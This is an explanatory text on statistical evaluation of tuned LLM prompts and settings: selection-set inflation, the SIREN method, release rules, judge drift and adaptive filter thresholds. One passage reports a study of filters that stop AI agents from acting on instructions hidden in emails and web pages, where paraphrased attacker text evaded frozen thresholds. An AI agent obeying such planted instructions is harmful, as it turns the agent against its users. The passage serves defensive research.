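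The plan for the main study was fixed in writing before the study began. The study used two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A program compared the answers with known correct ones, so judge bias could not affect the scores. The table gives averages over eight greedy runs, in percentage points. Inflation is the final selection score minus the accuracy on the 600 questions.

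| Model and task | Real gain, 16 selection items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with a selection set of 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the small set showed a 12.5-point improvement, but real accuracy fell slightly. Selecting with the larger set clearly improved the real result only on TREC.

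Tuning a system already in use starts from a reasonable setting, which leaves less room for real gains. Hu and Tang tested this by starting Qwen 3.5 4B from a competent instruction. In their four planned runs, the loops with 16 items reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, also overstated its gains when it started from its own best program. With 16 validation items it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

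Over 151 runs with 16 items, the loops' reported gains were too high by an average of 10.8 points, and shrinkage reduced this to 0.7. For individual combinations of model and task, however, errors in the greedy loops' corrected gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Reusing a selection set lets luck build up in the current instruction's score, which shifts the measured effects of all new candidates together.

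### Why stricter acceptance did not help the loops

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three such rules:

- A significance test between the best new version and the current one.
- A rule that picks the winner on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule based on how much earlier changes had helped or harmed in a pilot study.

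None of the alternative rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, although neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test lost more, giving up 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence to accept anything.

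Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance is less risky than it looks because, once an instruction has been accepted with a luckily high score, a new version has to beat that inflated score on the same items. A stricter rule makes replacing it even harder. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Hu and Tang got more useful results by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 new items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items had used on its candidates. The test removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. With 16 new items the typical error was 10.7 points, and with 128 it was 4.4. The average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so 64 items are enough to expose a large false gain but too few to confirm an ordinary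 real one. They estimate that confirming a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

### Repeated splits with SIREN

A single fresh test set gives one noisy answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that uses a pool of fresh prompts several times over. It starts when the search has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of settings.
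2. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a test half.
3. Give each setting a weight that rises with its score on the scoring half.
4. Use these weights to average the settings' scores on the test half.
5. Repeat this for ten splits and average the results.

Each split uses one set of prompts to weight the settings and a separate set to test them. A prompt that tests the settings in one split may still influence their weights in another. The confidence interval accounts for this with a bootstrap that gives the prompts random weights and doesn't require rerunning the search.

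Zhang and colleagues prove that, for large pools, the interval covers the expected score of the weighted rule with the stated probability. That rule deploys one setting from the shortlist at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The proof takes the shortlist as given, so it doesn't account for the different shortlist a repeated search might produce. It also doesn't apply to the score of the single top setting, the one most tuners deploy.

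This difference is large with the weights used in the experiments, which are proportional to e^score for scores between 0 and 1. If two settings score 0.70 and 0.65, their weights are 51% and 49%, so SIREN estimates something close to the plain average of the shortlist. Sharper weights would bring the rule closer to picking the winner, but the proof only works if the weights change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied settings, always picking the top scorer reduced the intervals' coverage to 89.8%, while smooth weights kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

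The main experiments tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference was the score of the weighted rule, and a winner can actually be better than a weighted average of the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared each estimate with the fresh-data score of its own rule, SIREN had no advantage, with an average error of 0.24 points against 0.22 for the winner's score.

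SIREN is therefore best suited to questions about a tuning procedure, such as whether tuning with a given budget beats the default. Someone who plans to release one particular setting can instead test it on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Why the final check needs reference labels

Testing on fresh prompts removes the effect of choosing a setting for its lucky scores, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias. In the worked example, the judge would still score strength 5 higher than strength 4, even though strength 4 is better. The final check therefore needs reference labels at both settings, because labels at strength 5 alone would not reveal the bias.

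### A release rule

The comparison that matters before release is between the new setting and the one in use. A simple rule is:

1. Pick one candidate, and write down the number of prompts and the conditions for release before seeing any results.
2. Draw fresh prompts from current use and generate outputs at both settings.
3. Have experts label the outputs without knowing which setting produced them.
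4. Calculate the average difference between the two settings and its 95% confidence interval.
5. Release the candidate if the whole interval is above zero and the candidate also meets any limit on its error rate. Otherwise keep the current setting.

Suppose experts label both outputs for 400 prompts as acceptable or not, and the two outputs get different labels on 60 prompts. If the candidate's output is the acceptable one on 38 of these and the current setting's on 22, the gain is 16/400, or 4 percentage points. The interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8, so the tuner releases the candidate. If the split is 35 to 25, the gain is 2.5 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 6.3, so the tuner keeps the current setting.

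The rule misses many small improvements. With 400 prompts and this much disagreement, a candidate that is truly 2.5 points better passes only about a quarter of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 1,900 prompts. A failed test means only that the evidence for changing the setting was too weak.

This rule is stricter than the greedy acceptance that the loops could not improve on. A release warrants the stricter rule because a bad release reaches users, whereas a loop gains from many steps and can undo a bad one in the next round. Hu and Tang also found that calibrated thresholds did improve single decisions on fresh data, mainly by accepting fewer changes.

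A tuner with records of past candidates can use a less strict threshold. If the aim is the highest expected quality, and earlier candidates had an average true effect of μ with a standard deviation of s, the Bayesian rule is to accept when

measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

where e is the standard error of the comparison. With μ = −1 point, s = 3 and e = 1.9, any measured gain above 0.4 points is enough, compared with about 3.8 points under the interval rule. If past candidates were neither better nor worse on average, any positive gain is enough. This makes sense when switching is cheap and a small loss does little harm. The interval rule is safer when a regression would be costly or when there is no reliable record of earlier changes.

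The test prompts are fresh for only the first candidate. If it fails and the tuner tries another on the same prompts, they become a selection set. Five candidates that are no better than the current setting each have a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is up to about 12%.

### What can invalidate a setting after release

| Change | What may go wrong | What the operator needs to redo |
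|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Scores shift, so thresholds and corrections based on them no longer fit | Compare the judge versions on a fixed labelled set, then recalibrate |
| New model version | The model writes different text, and an old steering vector may not suit its activations | Rebuild the vector, then repeat the audit and the search |
| New users or tasks | The prompts may have other error rates and other best settings | Label a new sample of outputs, separately for each type of prompt |

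A judge update affects users immediately if the judge runs in the live system, for example as a filter or as the scorer in best-of-N. If the judge only helped choose a steering strength, the update doesn't change the live system, but scores from before and after the update aren't comparable.

To detect a change in the judge, the operator can keep a fixed set of outputs labeled by experts and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the outputs stay the same, a shift in the scores beyond the usual random variation must come from the judge. Suppose 300 outputs average 70 with the old version and 73 with the new one, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 15. The 3-point shift then has a margin of error of only 1.7 points. The operator can also compare each version's scores with the labels to see which version is closer to the experts.

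The fixed set can't show how the judge handles outputs unlike those in the set. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and flags 2% of sound outputs, and 5% of live outputs are failures. The judged failure rate is 5.9%. New users then ask harder questions, and the true failure rate doubles to 10%. The new failures are also more convincing, so the judge now catches only 40% of all failures. The judged rate is now 0.4 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 5.8%. Scores on the fixed set also stay the same because the judge hasn't changed, so neither monitor shows that the failure rate has doubled.

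Reference labels on current outputs would expose the problem. If experts label 200 random outputs a month and the operator investigates whenever 16 or more are failures, a true failure rate of 5% triggers a false alarm in about 4% of months, while a rate of 10% triggers an investigation in about 86%. Adding these outputs to the fixed set also keeps that set closer to the outputs the judge scores in use.

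An overall failure rate can hide a problem in a small group. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, show that a limit on the average permits a rate of up to the limit divided by the group's share. With a 1% limit, a group that makes up 12% of outputs could have a failure rate of about 8%. They also give a bound for a threshold that stays frozen while the outputs change:

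new error rate ≤ limit + TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest change in the probability of any event between the old outputs and the new ones. If the error rate was limited to 2% on the old outputs and the TV is 0.1, the error rate on the new outputs could reach 12%. Operators rarely know the TV, so this bound is mainly a reason to recalibrate with new labels.

Rahman and colleagues tested filters that stop AI agents from acting on instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Frozen thresholds, set separately for different kinds of field, such as payment accounts, kept violations within a 2% limit in all eight changed conditions. In a harder test, the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in what the agent read, and a simpler frozen threshold let through 4.8% violations on average and 60% in the worst case. Separate thresholds recalibrated on new labels reduced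 violations to 0.04%, but recalibration can't make a weak filter more accurate. The filter's score had become almost useless, so the recalibrated thresholds blocked or altered 84% of harmless fields.

### Adjusting a threshold online

Instead of recalibrating now and then, the operator can adjust a filter's threshold after every output. Conformal decision theory, a framework for controlling average loss over a sequence of decisions, provides a simple rule. For a filter that gets stricter as its threshold rises, the rule is

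new threshold = threshold + η × (loss − limit)

The loss is 1 if the system released a bad output and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. With a limit of 2% and η = 0.01, each bad output released raises the threshold by 0.0098, and every other case lowers it by 0.0002. The increases and decreases cancel out when the system releases a bad output in one case out of 50, or 2%.

Adding up all the steps over T outputs gives

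average loss = limit + (last threshold − first threshold) / (η × T)

If the filter's scores never exceed 1, a threshold above 1 blocks everything. The loss is then zero and the threshold comes back down, so it can never rise above about 1.01. If the threshold starts at 0.90, the average loss is at most 3.1% after 1,000 outputs and 2.1% after 10,000. These limits hold however the users or the model change, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the outputs come from.

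The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time, so a long quiet spell could still be followed by a burst of failures. A quiet spell also loosens the filter, since 500 clean cases in a row lower the threshold by 0.1. The rule therefore pushes a low error rate up towards the limit as well as pushing a high one down, which makes it unsuitable for harms that the operator wants to be as rare as possible. A minimum threshold prevents the filter from becoming too loose. A larger η makes the threshold react faster to a burst but also swing more.

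The rule also requires the loss for every output it counts. Getting these losses from the judge is convenient, but then the rule controls only the judged rate. If the judge catches half of the bad outputs that the filter releases and never flags a sound one, a judged rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%. False alarms instead make the rule too strict. If the judge flags 3% of sound outputs, the system can release at most two thirds of its outputs within a 2% limit, even if none of them is bad.

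To control the true rate, the operator can apply the rule only to a random sample of outputs and have experts label the sampled outputs that the filter released. T then counts only the sampled outputs. If the operator samples 50 a day, it takes 20 days to reach the 1,000 needed to lower the guarantee to 3.1%.
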